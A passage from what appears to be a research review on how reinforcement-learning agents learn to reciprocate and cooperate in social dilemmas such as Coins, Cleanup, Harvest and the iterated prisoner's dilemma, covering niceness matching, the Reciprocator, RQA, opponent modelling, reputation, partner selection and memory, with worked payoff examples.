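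Hidden help would be a more serious problem in a social dilemma, where the giver loses something by helping and relies on the other agent to return the favour. A recipient can't return help that it never recognises. If it returns all the help it recognises and never cooperates otherwise, its responsiveness equals the share of help it recognises. In the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, helping is then worthwhile as long as that share is at least 37%. But cooperation between two such agents would soon break down, because they would often miss each other's help.

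An agent may also need to know its own past actions to reciprocate. Win-stay lose-shift and contrite tit-for-tat both depend on those actions. Agents in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments usually observe both players' previous moves, but an agent in a grid game may see only its surroundings. If recurrent agents fail to reciprocate in such a game, researchers can add each agent's last action to its input to test whether the missing information is the cause.

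## How can a learner judge a co-player's cooperativeness from behaviour?

Dropping the key in the Manitokan task is a single, identifiable act, but most games played over many steps have no move called "cooperate" or "defect". In Coins, taking the other agent's coin does harm, and walking towards it also does harm, to a lesser degree. To reciprocate, an agent must estimate from a series of such moves how cooperative its co-player has been.

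Approximate Markov tit-for-tat compares each of a co-player's moves with what a cooperative policy, trained in advance, would have done. Three later methods learn their estimates during play. All three measure how much an action changes a player's expected reward, but they differ in what the agent must observe and in the behaviour they use as a baseline.

### Matching a co-player's niceness

In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) trained two kinds of agent together. Innovators learn to maximise only their own reward. Imitators get an extra reward for being as nice to the innovator as it is to them, so an innovator that behaves badly soon loses reward as a result.

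An imitator calculates this extra reward in four steps:

1. It learns V(s), the discounted reward it can expect when the innovator is in state s, and Q(s, a), the reward it can expect when the innovator then takes action a. This requires the innovator's states and actions, and the imitator's own rewards.
2. It scores the niceness of each act as n(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).
3. It adds up the innovator's scores, multiplying each by γ for every step that has passed since the act, with γ below 1. This gives the innovator's niceness, N.
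4. It scores its own acts with the same two functions and receives an extra reward of −(its own N − the innovator's N)².

The imitator doesn't need to observe the innovator's rewards, because the method assumes that each player's actions affect the other in the same way. It therefore works only in symmetric games. Eccles and colleagues made Coins symmetric by swapping the coin colours in the innovator's view.

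Suppose each stolen coin scores −1 and the innovator steals one. The imitator's extra reward falls to −1. If the imitator steals a coin in return, the two totals nearly match and the penalty almost disappears. If it doesn't, the penalty fades over time, and it fades more slowly when γ is higher.

In Coins, a selfish innovator and an imitator earned more together than two selfish agents did, and more of the coins went to their owners. But they fell short of the near-perfect cooperation that approximate Markov tit-for-tat had achieved. Eccles and colleagues suggest that tit-for-tat gives a clearer signal because it switches between two distinct policies. One of their results supports this, since imitators that counted stolen coins also fell short, even though they identified every theft correctly. Errors in judging the innovator therefore can't explain the whole gap.

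The learned scores were sensible. Over 100 games, taking the imitator's coin scored −0.35 on average, while taking one's own coin or no coin scored almost zero. Moves towards the imitator's coin also scored below zero in the example that Eccles and colleagues show.

The imitator loses 2 points when a coin is stolen, but the score is only −0.35, probably partly because V already includes the harm the imitator expects. If an innovator standing next to the coin takes it four times out of five, the expected loss is 1.6, so taking the coin scores only −0.4. If the innovator always takes it, the theft scores zero. The imitator can still match this behaviour, because it judges its own acts against the same V. However, it has no data on what would happen if the innovator left the coin alone. Eccles and colleagues therefore added a penalty for actions that the innovator rarely takes.

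To check whether this penalty alone could explain the cooperation, they tested it in Cleanup, a five-player river-cleaning game similar to CleanUp-lite. Agents that copied the innovator's action probabilities without matching its niceness did no better than selfish agents. When copies of a trained innovator continued learning without imitators, they soon cleaned less, so the imitators' responses had been sustaining the cooperation.

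### Keeping a balance of influence

An imitator compares two totals. The Reciprocator, which Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, introduced, keeps a balance of what the two agents have done for each other. Let x be the influence of the co-player's act on the Reciprocator's expected reward, and y the influence of the Reciprocator's act on the co-player's expected reward. In each case, influence is the expected reward given the act, minus the average over the acts that the agent usually takes in that situation. The balance B and the extra reward at step t are

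B(t) = B(t − 1) + x(t) − y(t)

extra reward = B(t − 1) × y(t).

The extra reward is positive when the Reciprocator helps a co-player that has helped it or harms one that has harmed it. Subtracting y lets the agents balance out past help and harm, so that one offence doesn't lead to endless punishment.

In the donation game with b = 3, suppose both agents have been cooperating half the time and only the current round's payoffs count. Cooperation gives the other agent 3 instead of an average of 1.5, so its influence is 1.5, and the influence of defection is −1.5. If the Reciprocator cooperates and the co-player defects, the balance falls from 0 to −3. In the next round, the Reciprocator's reward rises by 4.5 if it defects and falls by 4.5 if it cooperates. If it defects while the co-player cooperates, the balance returns to 0.

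Zhou and colleagues tested the Reciprocator in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation earns −1 and mutual defection −2. Two ordinary learners playing each other earned −1.98 each. When an ordinary learner played a Reciprocator instead, it earned −1.06 and the Reciprocator −1.03. This pairing is a stronger test than a match between two Reciprocators, because their extra rewards change the game for both players. The Reciprocator also scored only slightly less than MFOS, a method that trains in advance against learning opponents, earning −1.06 to MFOS's −0.98 when the two played each other.

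In Coins, an ordinary learner facing a Reciprocator came to prefer coins of its own colour. Two Reciprocators playing each other earned about 8 points per 32-step game. Zhou and colleagues compare this with a score of about 2, taken from the original LOLA paper, for LOLA agents that had to estimate each other's policies.

This measure's weakness is that it records departures from habit. If a co-player cooperates 99% of the time, one more cooperative act has an influence of only 0.03 in the donation game. If it always defects, another defection has no influence at all. In simulated prisoner's dilemmas, Zhou and colleagues saw the Reciprocator's extra reward fade once the ordinary learner had become a predictable cooperator. The Reciprocator then began to exploit the learner. The exploitation and the learner's response revived the extra reward, the Reciprocator returned to cooperating, and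 the cycle began again.

The Reciprocator slows this process by keeping a record of earlier games. In Coins it estimated normal behaviour from the last four rounds of training, each containing 2,048 games of 32 steps, or 262,144 steps in total. A co-player therefore can't reset the standard immediately by changing its behaviour. Within a game, the Reciprocator also needs the running balance to calculate its reward and a recurrent policy to carry information about earlier moves. Coins doesn't test this memory very well, because the current state of the game often reveals what the agents did earlier, a finding by Khan and colleagues that Zhou and colleagues cite.

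### A running test for defection

*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) returns to switching between two policies, but its agent can learn both while playing. Reciprocal Q-Augmentation (RQA) first models the co-player. A recurrent encoder condenses past states and both agents' actions into a latent variable, a short list of numbers that summarises how the co-player is behaving. The model uses this variable and the current state to predict how the co-player would respond to each action the agent might take.

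The agent then asks how it would fare in the co-player's place. Let Q(s, a, b) be its own expected return when it takes action a and the co-player takes b, and let b̂ be the predicted response to a. The agent learns a cooperative and a defecting policy from

Qᶜ(s, a, b) = Q(s, a, b) + αQ(s, b̂, a)

Qᴰ(s, a, b) = Q(s, a, b) − αQ(s, b̂, a).

The second term reverses the roles, and α sets its weight. Morri and colleagues used a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 4 for exploiting and 0 for being exploited. If α = 1 and only the current round counts, an agent that expects cooperation gets a value under Qᶜ of 3 + 3 = 6 for cooperating and 4 + 0 = 4 for defecting. If it expects defection, the values are 0 + 4 = 4 for cooperating and 1 + 1 = 2 for defecting. The cooperative policy therefore cooperates even with a defector, so the agent needs a rule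 for when to stop using it.

That rule is a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test, which Page introduced in 1954. At each step the agent calculates

δ(t) = Σ πᶜ(b′ | s) Qᶜ(s, a, b′) − Qᶜ(s, a, b)

G(t) = max(0, G(t − 1) + δ(t)).

The sum runs over the co-player's possible actions b′, and πᶜ is the agent's own cooperative policy. δ is therefore the value the agent would expect if the co-player followed πᶜ, minus the value it expects given what the co-player actually did. When G passes a threshold, the agent plays its defecting policy for K steps, resets G to zero and starts cooperating again.

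For example, suppose πᶜ cooperates 95% of the time and the threshold is 5. A cooperating agent expects a payoff of 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 from the current round alone. Each defection by the co-player adds 2.85 to G, and each cooperative act subtracts 0.15, though G can't fall below zero.

| Round | Co-player's act | δ | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | −0.15 | 0 |
| 2 | Defects | 2.85 | 2.85 |
| 3 | Cooperates | −0.15 | 2.70 |
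| 4 | Cooperates | −0.15 | 2.55 |
| 5 | Defects | 2.85 | 5.40, so the agent starts punishing |

Because G can't fall below zero, a co-player can't build up credit by cooperating. After 1,000 cooperative rounds, two defections in a row would still trigger punishment, whereas a CCC agent, which averages over the whole game, could tolerate a long run of defections. With K = 2, a constant defector earns 4, 4, 1 and 1 in each cycle, an average of 2.5 per round, which is less than the 3 it would earn by cooperating. But a co-player could defect once every twenty rounds without punishment, because the 19 cooperative rounds in between bring G back to zero.

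The role-reversal term in Qᶜ doesn't depend on what the co-player has just done, so it cancels out of δ. As the formulas are written, the opponent model helps the agent learn its two policies but doesn't directly affect the decision to punish.

Morri and colleagues tested the switch against agents trained with PPO. They either trained the RQA policies beforehand and froze them, or let them learn during play. Without the switch, the cooperative policy earned 0.7 per round in the prisoner's dilemma while PPO earned 3.7. In the traveller's dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10 and gains by slightly undercutting the other. The next table shows the two players' combined reward with the switch.

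| Game | Best possible | Two PPO agents | PPO with frozen RQA | PPO with learning RQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| Stag hunt | 8 | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 20 | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

The prisoner's dilemma result is the strongest evidence for the method, because PPO kept its selfish reward and still learned to cooperate. The results in CleanUp-Lite, the two-player river game, are less clear. Combined reward was 14 for two PPO agents, 16 for PPO with a switching agent and 18 for PPO with an agent that always used the cooperative policy, but the reported ranges overlap. Morri and colleagues suggest that coordination matters more than exploitation in this game. The results may also be less clear because the role-reversal formula swaps the agents' actions but not their positions on the grid.

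Morri and colleagues also trained RQA agents against copies of themselves, but they report no match between two agents that both use the switch. Two such agents might keep punishing each other in turn. With the threshold and K from the example, if A punishes B for two rounds, B's G reaches 5.70, so B punishes A for two rounds, which triggers A's test again.

### What each method needs to see

RQA's agents see the full state of the game and every action, but not their co-player's rewards. Their success shows that agents can reciprocate without knowing each other's rewards, but it doesn't show whether they can do so when actions are hidden. The table compares the three methods with CCC and with self-referenced social preferences, a related method from 2026.

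| Method | Co-player's actions | Co-player's rewards | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCC | Not needed during play | Needed in training only | A simulator and policies trained in advance |
| Niceness matching | Needed, along with its states | Not needed | A symmetric game |
| Reciprocator | Needed, along with the full state | Needed | Records of earlier games |
| RQA | Needed, along with the full state | Not needed | Same actions and similar incentives for both players |
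| Self-referenced preferences | Needed in training, along with its observations | Not needed | A reward model that also suits the other agents |

RQA may need slightly more information than its entry suggests. Morri and colleagues write that it requires no access to the co-player's policy, but their formula for updating the agent's policy averages over the co-player's action probabilities, which the agent would have to estimate.

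In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) had each agent learn to predict its own rewards and then apply that model to what it observed happening to others. The agent used the resulting estimates to take account of others' welfare or inequality, so the method is not primarily about reciprocity. The best version earned a higher collective return than plain PPO in all three social dilemmas tested. One version still supported cooperation when agents had a restricted view, though each agent still received the others' observations and actions during training.

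### Modelling others from local observations

An agent that can't see its co-player's actions might still infer them from what it does see. In their survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, Albrecht and Stone (2017) found relatively little work on learning models of behaviour under partial observability, and most of it concerned games such as poker.

*Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht, 2020) introduces LIAM, a method for modelling other agents from local information. A recurrent encoder summarises the agent's own observations and actions. During training, a second network learns to reconstruct the other agents' observations and actions from that summary, so the encoder learns to include whatever helps predict them. After training, the agent discards the second network and acts on local information alone.

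In three games, LIAM's returns were closer to those of an agent with full information about the others than to those of an agent with no explicit model of them. In a communication game, LIAM reconstructed the other agent's actions with more than 90% accuracy after ten steps. Accuracy was lower in a foraging game and a chase, where the other agents were sometimes out of view. Removing the agent's own actions from the encoder's input reduced returns in the communication game, which fits Malenfant and Richards' finding that agents may need to know their own past actions.

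Wallace, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *TransAM*, replaced the recurrent encoder with a transformer and tested it in four cooperative, competitive or mixed environments. Petran and Edelkamp (2026), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, trained a transformer to predict which food an opponent was heading for when much of the map was hidden. Their model made learning more stable and helped against an unfamiliar opponent that was also foraging, but it brought no advantage against one that only tracked the agent.

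None of these three studies used a social dilemma. LIAM and TransAM learned to respond to co-players with fixed policies, so they did not need to give the co-players a reason to cooperate. In Petran and Edelkamp's constant-sum game, whatever one player gained the other lost, so the players could not both gain by cooperating.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), agents learned to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma after training against a varied group of co-players, whose strategies they had to infer from the history of play. But that history includes the agent's own actions and rewards, which together reveal what the co-player did in each round, so the co-player's actions were effectively observable.

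Better inference may also have little effect on cooperation if an agent has no reason to act on it. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026), agents that learned about their partner's cooperativeness and reciprocity cooperated only slightly more often than agents with a fixed model. When agents gave their partner's welfare a weight of 0.2, the mutual cooperation rate was 1.8% with a fixed model and 2.2% with learning. At 0.3, the rates were 11.7% and 13.7%, and from 0.5 upwards mutual cooperation was near its maximum with or without learning.

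A direct test would combine a local model such as LIAM with a rule for reciprocating, in a game like Fishery where the co-player acts out of sight. The missing fish would give the model evidence of what the co-player did. Papoudakis and colleagues note that if the other agent's actions don't affect what the agent observes, LIAM can learn only an average of how others might behave. An agent relying on that average would treat cooperators and defectors alike.

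## How can an agent in a group tell who defected?

In a group of more than two agents, a filthy river or a stripped orchard shows only that somebody defected. An agent that can't identify the defector can still withdraw its own cooperation, but this also hurts everyone else who benefits from it.

It can be very hard to tell who defected in a public goods game. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) describes a standard version in which four players each receive 20 tokens and can put them into a common pot. The pot grows by 60% and the players share it equally, so each token contributed returns 0.4 to every player, including its contributor. The table gives the payoffs when each player contributes everything or nothing.

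| Number of contributors | Each contributor earns | Each free rider earns |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – |
| 3 | 24 | 44 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 |
| 0 | – | 20 |

When everyone cooperates, one player can raise its payoff from 32 to 44 by keeping its tokens. If another player retaliates by doing the same, the free rider's payoff falls to 36, which is still more than 32, while the two players who still contribute drop from 24 to 16. The free rider ends up worse off than under full cooperation only if at least two of the three others retaliate. Anyone who sees only the size of the pot can't tell retaliation from more free riding.

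### Cleanup and Harvest

Many experiments on groups of learning agents use two grid games, Cleanup and Harvest. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses versions in which five agents collect apples for a reward of 1 each.

Cleanup has the same dilemma as CleanUp-lite, the two-player river game. Once waste covers 40% of the river, no apples grow. The river starts this dirty, so nobody earns anything until somebody cleans it. The orchard is some distance away, so an agent can't clean and pick apples at the same time.

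In Harvest, agents defect by picking too many apples. An apple grows back only if at least one other apple remains within two squares. Regrowth takes 200 steps on average with one apple that close, 50 with two, and 20 with three or more. If agents strip a patch completely, it never recovers.

Defection is easier to attribute in Harvest than in Cleanup. Anyone watching when an agent picks the last apples in a Harvest patch can see which agent defected. In Cleanup, defection is a failure to clean, and a free rider in the orchard looks the same as an agent that has just spent 100 steps cleaning and come back to eat. An observer can tell them apart only if it saw the river earlier and recognises who was there.

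### How much of the map is in view

Each agent in the 2018 experiments saw the 225 cells in a 15 by 15 square centred on itself. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) adopted the same default settings and gives map sizes of 20 by 25 for Cleanup and 24 by 26 for Harvest. McKee and colleagues describe a smaller Cleanup map of 23 by 16. The table shows how much of each map such a window covers. The average assumes the agent is equally likely to be on any cell.

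| Map | Cells | Most the window can cover | Average | From a corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup, 20 × 25 | 500 | 45% | 31% | 13% |
| Cleanup, 23 × 16 | 368 | 61% | 39% | 17% |
| Harvest, 24 × 26 | 624 | 36% | 26% | 10% |

If two agents each stand on a random cell, the average is also the chance that one can see the other. But agents don't spread out evenly, and in Cleanup the layout matters more than the average. Agents see seven cells in each direction, so one picking apples more than seven cells from the river can't see anyone cleaning it.

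### Fining a particular agent

Both games let an agent fire a beam that fines another agent. A successful fine takes 1 reward from the agent that fires and 50 from the target. Because nobody else loses reward, fining is much more precise than withdrawing cooperation. It works even if agents rarely get caught, because taking one extra apple stops being worthwhile once it raises the chance of a fine by two percentage points. But fines only deter defection if they hit defectors more often than cooperators. If agents fire at random, defecting doesn't change an agent's risk of being fined.

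A fine doesn't require the user to recognise the target later. An agent that sees another stripping a patch can fine it on the spot. However, a selfish agent has little reason to pay for a fine when most of the benefit goes to others. Hughes and colleagues supplied a reason by making agents averse to inequality. Each agent i learns from the adjusted reward

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0).

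Here rᵢ is the agent's own reward, N is the number of agents, and e is a running total of an agent's rewards in which older rewards count for less. The sums run over the other agents. The α term penalises an agent when others have earned more than it has, a kind of envy, and the β term penalises it when it has earned more than they have, a kind of guilt.

Suppose an agent's running total is 2, a free rider's is 10 and the other three agents' are 1. With α = 5, the agent's envy penalty is 5/4 × 8 = 10 per step. If the agent fines the free rider, its own total falls to 1 and the free rider's to −40, so the envy penalty disappears until the free rider's total recovers. With β = 0.05, the free rider's guilt penalty is about 0.44 per step. The free rider can reduce this penalty by cleaning the river, because the others then earn more.

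To calculate these penalties, an agent must know what everyone else has been earning. Hughes and colleagues let each agent observe every player's running total at every step, including players it couldn't see. These totals are useful evidence of who has been free riding, since agents earn nothing while they clean. But the totals don't show how a player earned its rewards, so an agent that found a good patch or picks apples skilfully may look like a defector. The agent also has to aim its beam at the right player.

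In Harvest, a single envious agent out of five could keep the apples from running out by fining defectors. This worked only if its envy coincided with the overpicking. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty, effective policing did not develop. The fines also destroyed a large part of the group's gains.

Envy didn't help in Cleanup, where a fine can discourage an agent from picking apples but doesn't make cleaning more attractive. Guilt worked better. In groups of five guilty agents, two came to clean consistently, without the group relying on fines. Most of the group had to feel guilty for this to work, because a selfish agent could exploit the rest.

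Hughes and colleagues don't show that agents identified defectors, but they suggest two other reasons why fines might mostly hit defectors. In Harvest, an agent that moves away to avoid being fined may give the apples it leaves behind time to regrow. Agents that fine others may also avoid fining each other, because the one fined could retaliate.

### Identifiable and anonymous groups

McKee and colleagues tested whether people and learning agents cooperate more in Cleanup when they can tell each other apart. They recruited 120 people through University College London and divided them into 24 groups of five. Each group played seven games of about two minutes in each of two conditions, and half the groups started with each.

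In the identifiable condition, every player had a different colour, and five bars on the screen showed how much each had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, all the other players were lavender, and each player saw only their own bar. The 27-by-27-cell view could show the whole map from the middle, but part of the map was out of view in 94.3% of steps. In both conditions, players could spend 4 points to take 40 from another player.

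For the artificial groups, McKee and colleagues trained 120 independent learners in each condition. Each agent had a recurrent network and learned from 100 million steps of play in randomly drawn groups. The researchers then divided each population into 24 groups, and each group played seven games without further learning.

Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) later reinterpreted the same experiments in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*. Their averages appear below. People and agents played with different settings, so the useful comparison is between conditions rather than between people and agents.

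| Average per game | Identifiable | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| People: group's points | 1,227 | 982 |
| People: steps spent cleaning | 396 | 337 |
| People: turn-taking score | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Agents: group's points | 604 | 339 |
| Agents: steps spent cleaning | 422 | 299 |
| Agents: turn-taking score | 0.75 | 0.56 |

Identifiable groups of people cleaned 18% more and earned 25% more than anonymous ones. Identifiable groups of agents cleaned 41% more and earned 78% more. Anonymous groups of people still cleaned 85% as much as identifiable ones, so Hughes and colleagues overstate the human results when they write, in the 2025 version, that anonymity destroys cooperation.

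The experiment doesn't show which information made people clean more, because the colours and the bars changed together. People may have cleaned more because they could monitor others, or because others could monitor them. In a questionnaire, 94% said they had paid attention to the five bars. On average, they rated their worry about what others thought of their cleaning at 4.0 out of 7 in the identifiable condition and 1.8 in the anonymous one.

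Both versions of the paper conclude that identifiable groups cooperated by taking turns. This would help with attribution, since everyone would know whose turn it was when the river got dirty. The turn-taking score is 0 if the same player makes every trip to the river, and 1 if all four others go before anyone goes again. If five players went equally often but in random order, the score would average 0.59. The identifiable agents scored well above this, but the people scored only 0.62. Human groups with higher scores did earn more, but their average score is little evidence of an orderly rotation.

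### What the concern for reputation contributes

The artificial agents had a built-in reason to care about contributions. McKee and colleagues added this term to each agent's reward:

−α × max(c̄ − c, 0) − β × max(c − c̄, 0).

Here c is how much the agent has recently cleaned, and c̄ is the group average. Cleaning that an agent did 23 steps ago counts about half as much as cleaning it does now. McKee and colleagues set α between 2.4 and 3.0 and β between 0.16 and 0.20, so the penalty for falling short of the average is about 15 times the penalty for exceeding it by the same amount.

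This reward term depends only on the agent's own contribution and the average, so an agent that knew the average but not who had cleaned would receive the same reward. An agent that shirks also receives the penalty whether or not anyone treats it worse. The agents therefore didn't have to learn that a bad reputation has consequences, and the results don't show that they used information about individuals to reciprocate.

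The anonymous condition also changed what the agents were rewarded for, because the program calculated the extra reward term from the contribution information it gave each agent. The two versions of the paper describe that information differently. According to McKee and colleagues, anonymous agents received information only about contributions within nine cells, whereas in the 2025 version, the program added substantial noise to the information.

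On the first account, an agent picking apples far from the river would receive no information about distant cleaners. The group average would then look lower than it was, and the agent would receive a smaller penalty for not cleaning. This weaker incentive may be why anonymous agents cleaned less, even if better information would not otherwise have changed their behaviour. A group of purely selfish agents with access to everyone's contributions would have helped separate these explanations, but the design didn't include one.

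Anastassacos, García and colleagues found in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that a reputation mechanism alone did not lead reinforcement learners to cooperate, but could do so when combined with intrinsic rewards. This gives a reason to doubt that information alone would have been enough.

In the 2025 version, Hughes and colleagues predict that anonymity would not affect inequity-averse agents, because those agents respond to how rewards are distributed and not to who receives them. They make a similar prediction for imitators that match the niceness of others. They test neither prediction experimentally, and the first assumes that anonymous agents would still know everyone's rewards.

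The nine-cell range is the closest these studies come to testing how far agents can see. It would cover about 55% of the cells on a 23-by-16 map, on average. But none of the studies varied the size of the visual window while keeping the rewards and other inputs fixed, and none varied whether bystanders could see a fine. A direct test of attribution would give agents the true group average in every condition and vary only whether they could link contributions to individuals.

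### Choosing partners by their record

Agents that can choose their partners can also avoid punishing the innocent by no longer dealing with a defector while continuing to cooperate with everyone else. Each agent in a pair can tell whether the other defected, but to choose a partner, an agent needs to know how others have behaved in games it didn't play.

In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2020) trained Q-learners to choose a partner and then play a prisoner's dilemma. Every agent could see the most recent behaviour of all potential partners. Over 14 runs, the agents learned to cooperate most of the time after about 15,000 episodes. When the researchers paired agents at random, the agents quickly learned to defect and never learned to cooperate.

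In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability* (Leung, Turrini and colleagues, 2026), agents couldn't see games between other agents. In the main experiments, 30 agents played a prisoner's dilemma in which each player got 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector got 4 and the cooperator got 0. Each agent chose a partner in every round, and the chosen agent couldn't refuse. An agent knew only the last action each of the others had taken against it, and used this record to choose a partner and decide whether to cooperate.

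Leung and colleagues then added a randomly chosen observer to each game. The observer saw both players' actions and updated its own record. They also tested agents that sometimes had access to everyone's latest actions. In addition, they varied whether only the agent that chose its partner updated its partner-choice policy after a game, or both agents did.

| Information about other agents | Mutual cooperation |
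|---|---|
| Own experience, only the choosing agent updates | below 20% |
| Own experience, both agents update | above 40% |
| Everyone's latest acts, available 30% of the time | about 85% |
| One observer per game, 30 agents | above 90% |
| One observer per game, 50 agents | about 85% |
| Two observers per game, 50 agents | above 90% |

A single observer per game adds little information. With 30 agents there are 30 games in a round, so each agent observes one game on average and sees two acts. It therefore observes any particular agent about once every 15 rounds. With 50 agents the interval grows to 25 rounds, and adding a second observer per game shortens it to about 12. Cooperation rates fell when the interval grew and recovered when it shortened.

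Agents that relied on their own experience chose an average of 1.5 different partners per episode, compared with 4.26 when games had observers. Leung and colleagues suggest that poorly informed agents stay with partners they know, which becomes a disadvantage when those partners change their behaviour.

Choosing partners well doesn't fully protect a cooperator, because a defector can still choose it, and it can't refuse. Defectors often chose agents that always cooperated. In the observer experiments, cooperation spread only after more agents had learned tit-for-tat, which made defection less rewarding. When agents explored by choosing a random action or partner 5% of the time instead of 1%, more of them learned to cooperate unconditionally. This left the population more vulnerable to defectors, and mutual cooperation stayed below 80%.

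The agents without observers could also have played tit-for-tat, because they knew what each partner had last done to them and their policies could respond to it. Most learned to defect anyway. The missing information about third parties changed which partners they met and what they learned from those partners, but it didn't prevent direct reciprocity.

Observers can identify who defected, but they may misjudge why. Each agent records only the latest act it knows of by each other agent, not what came before it. If a tit-for-tat player defects against a known defector, the observer records a defection for both. When the observer next meets the tit-for-tat player, it cannot tell from its record that the defection was a punishment.

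## What do memory and recurrent networks add?

With a longer record, the agents that Leung and colleagues trained might have been able to tell a punishment from an unprovoked defection. Memory can serve a reciprocating agent in three ways:

- It can recall the co-player's last act, which is all that tit-for-tat requires.
- It can combine evidence from many rounds, so that a single misread act matters less.
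- It can track how the co-player's policy changes from one episode to the next. An episode is one complete game, of 100 rounds for example, and learning agents usually update their policies between episodes.

An agent needs far more memory to combine evidence or track a changing policy than to recall a single act. How much more depends on how the agent stores what it has seen.

### The cost of a longer history

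The simplest way to give an agent memory is a history window, which shows it both players' actions in the last k rounds. Each round of a prisoner's dilemma has four possible outcomes, so a window of k rounds can hold 4ᵏ different histories. A Q-learner with a lookup table treats each history as a separate state and stores two values for it, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

Longer observation windows help when observations are noisy. Suppose an agent misreads one act in ten and has to tell a co-player that always cooperates from one that defects at random half the time. The cooperator appears to defect in 10% of rounds and the random defector in 50%. The agent counts the apparent defections in its window and flags the co-player as a possible defector if the count reaches a threshold.

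| Rounds in window | Possible histories | Threshold | Cooperators wrongly suspected | Half-time defectors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 2 | 8% | 19% |
| 10 | about 1 million | 3 | 7% | 5% |
| 20 | about 1.1 trillion | 6 | 1% | 2% |

With 20 rounds of memory the agent rarely makes a mistake, but no learner could fill in a table with an entry for every 20-round history. Even with ten rounds of memory, two agents acting at random would produce any particular history only about once in a million rounds.

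The shortage of experience is worst for the histories that matter most to reciprocity. If each agent has drifted towards defection and independently cooperates in one round out of ten, both cooperate in 1% of rounds, and they do so three times in a row about once in a million rounds. A learner with a three-round window therefore gets almost no data about what follows sustained cooperation.

Most of these histories don't need separate entries. In the example above, only the number of apparent defections matters, and a 20-round window has 21 possible counts. A recurrent network can take advantage of this by computing a new internal state after each round from the old state and the latest observation. It uses the same weights every time, so the network doesn't grow with the length of the game. It can also apply what it learns from one history to similar ones.

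But a recurrent network has to learn what to remember, using rewards that may arrive long after the relevant event. It would have to discover for itself a rule like CCC's running total of rewards. The agents in the Manitokan task all had recurrent policies, and most still failed to learn to pass on the key.

### Tables against networks

In an early study, *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Sandholm and Crites (1996) compared these two kinds of memory. They trained Q-learners against either tit-for-tat or another Q-learner, and varied how many past rounds the agents received, whether they used lookup tables or recurrent networks, and how long they kept exploring.

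All the agents learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat, but all had difficulty against another learner, which kept changing its behaviour and had no built-in tendency to reward cooperation. The agents with longer histories, lookup tables and longer periods of exploration did best.

Even the agents that did best did not do well. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning and Adaptive Neural Networks*, a report on the project that funded the work, Barto (1996) describes the results between learners as inconsistent and concludes that such games need more sophisticated algorithms. The same kinds of agent, with the same kinds of memory, found the best reply to tit-for-tat, which reliably reciprocates, but struggled with a partner that did not. This suggests that memory was not the main obstacle.

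Vassiliades, Cleanthous and Christodoulou (2011), in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, cite Sandholm and Crites for the finding that lookup tables gave better results than simple recurrent networks and learned faster. They cite it to justify using tables in their own work, so it isn't independent confirmation. The finding is plausible for a game with few states, because updating one table entry leaves the others unchanged, whereas adjusting a network's weights to improve its response to one history can worsen its response to another. But it concerns the simple networks of the 1990s, and some of the later agents described below used more capable recurrent networks and did cooperate.

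Vassiliades and colleagues also report increasing mutual cooperation without lengthening the history, by changing the rewards from which the agents learned. Their table-based agents saw only both players' last actions. The game's payoffs were 5 for exploiting the other player, 4 for mutual cooperation, −2 for mutual defection and −3 for being exploited. In some runs, the agents learned instead from internal rewards of 3.81, 1.76, −44.82 and −46.32, which the researchers had found by searching for values that made two Q-learners cooperate.

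The internal rewards still form a prisoner's dilemma, but they make mutual defection far worse for both players. If both use win-stay lose-shift, a single defection leads to one round of mutual defection. The defector gains 1 and then loses 6 under the original payoffs, but gains about 2 and then loses about 47 under the internal rewards. The agents already had enough memory to reciprocate, and the stronger incentive made them more likely to do so.

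### What a second round of memory can do

Longer memory can also create cooperative equilibria that aren't possible with one round of memory. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, win-stay lose-shift doesn't deter defection if a player discounts the future at all, because its punishment lasts only one round.

A stricter version cooperates only if both players made the same move in each of the last two rounds. After one player defects, both now defect for two rounds and then return to cooperation. The defector gains 2 at once and loses 2 in each of the next two rounds, so defection doesn't pay as long as

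2δ + 2δ² ≥ 2,

which holds for δ above about 0.62. A player that always defects earns 5, 1 and 1 in turn, an average of 2.33 instead of the 3 it would earn against ordinary win-stay lose-shift. The stricter version is an equilibrium for any δ above that threshold. The price is that every accident now costs the players two rounds of cooperation instead of one.

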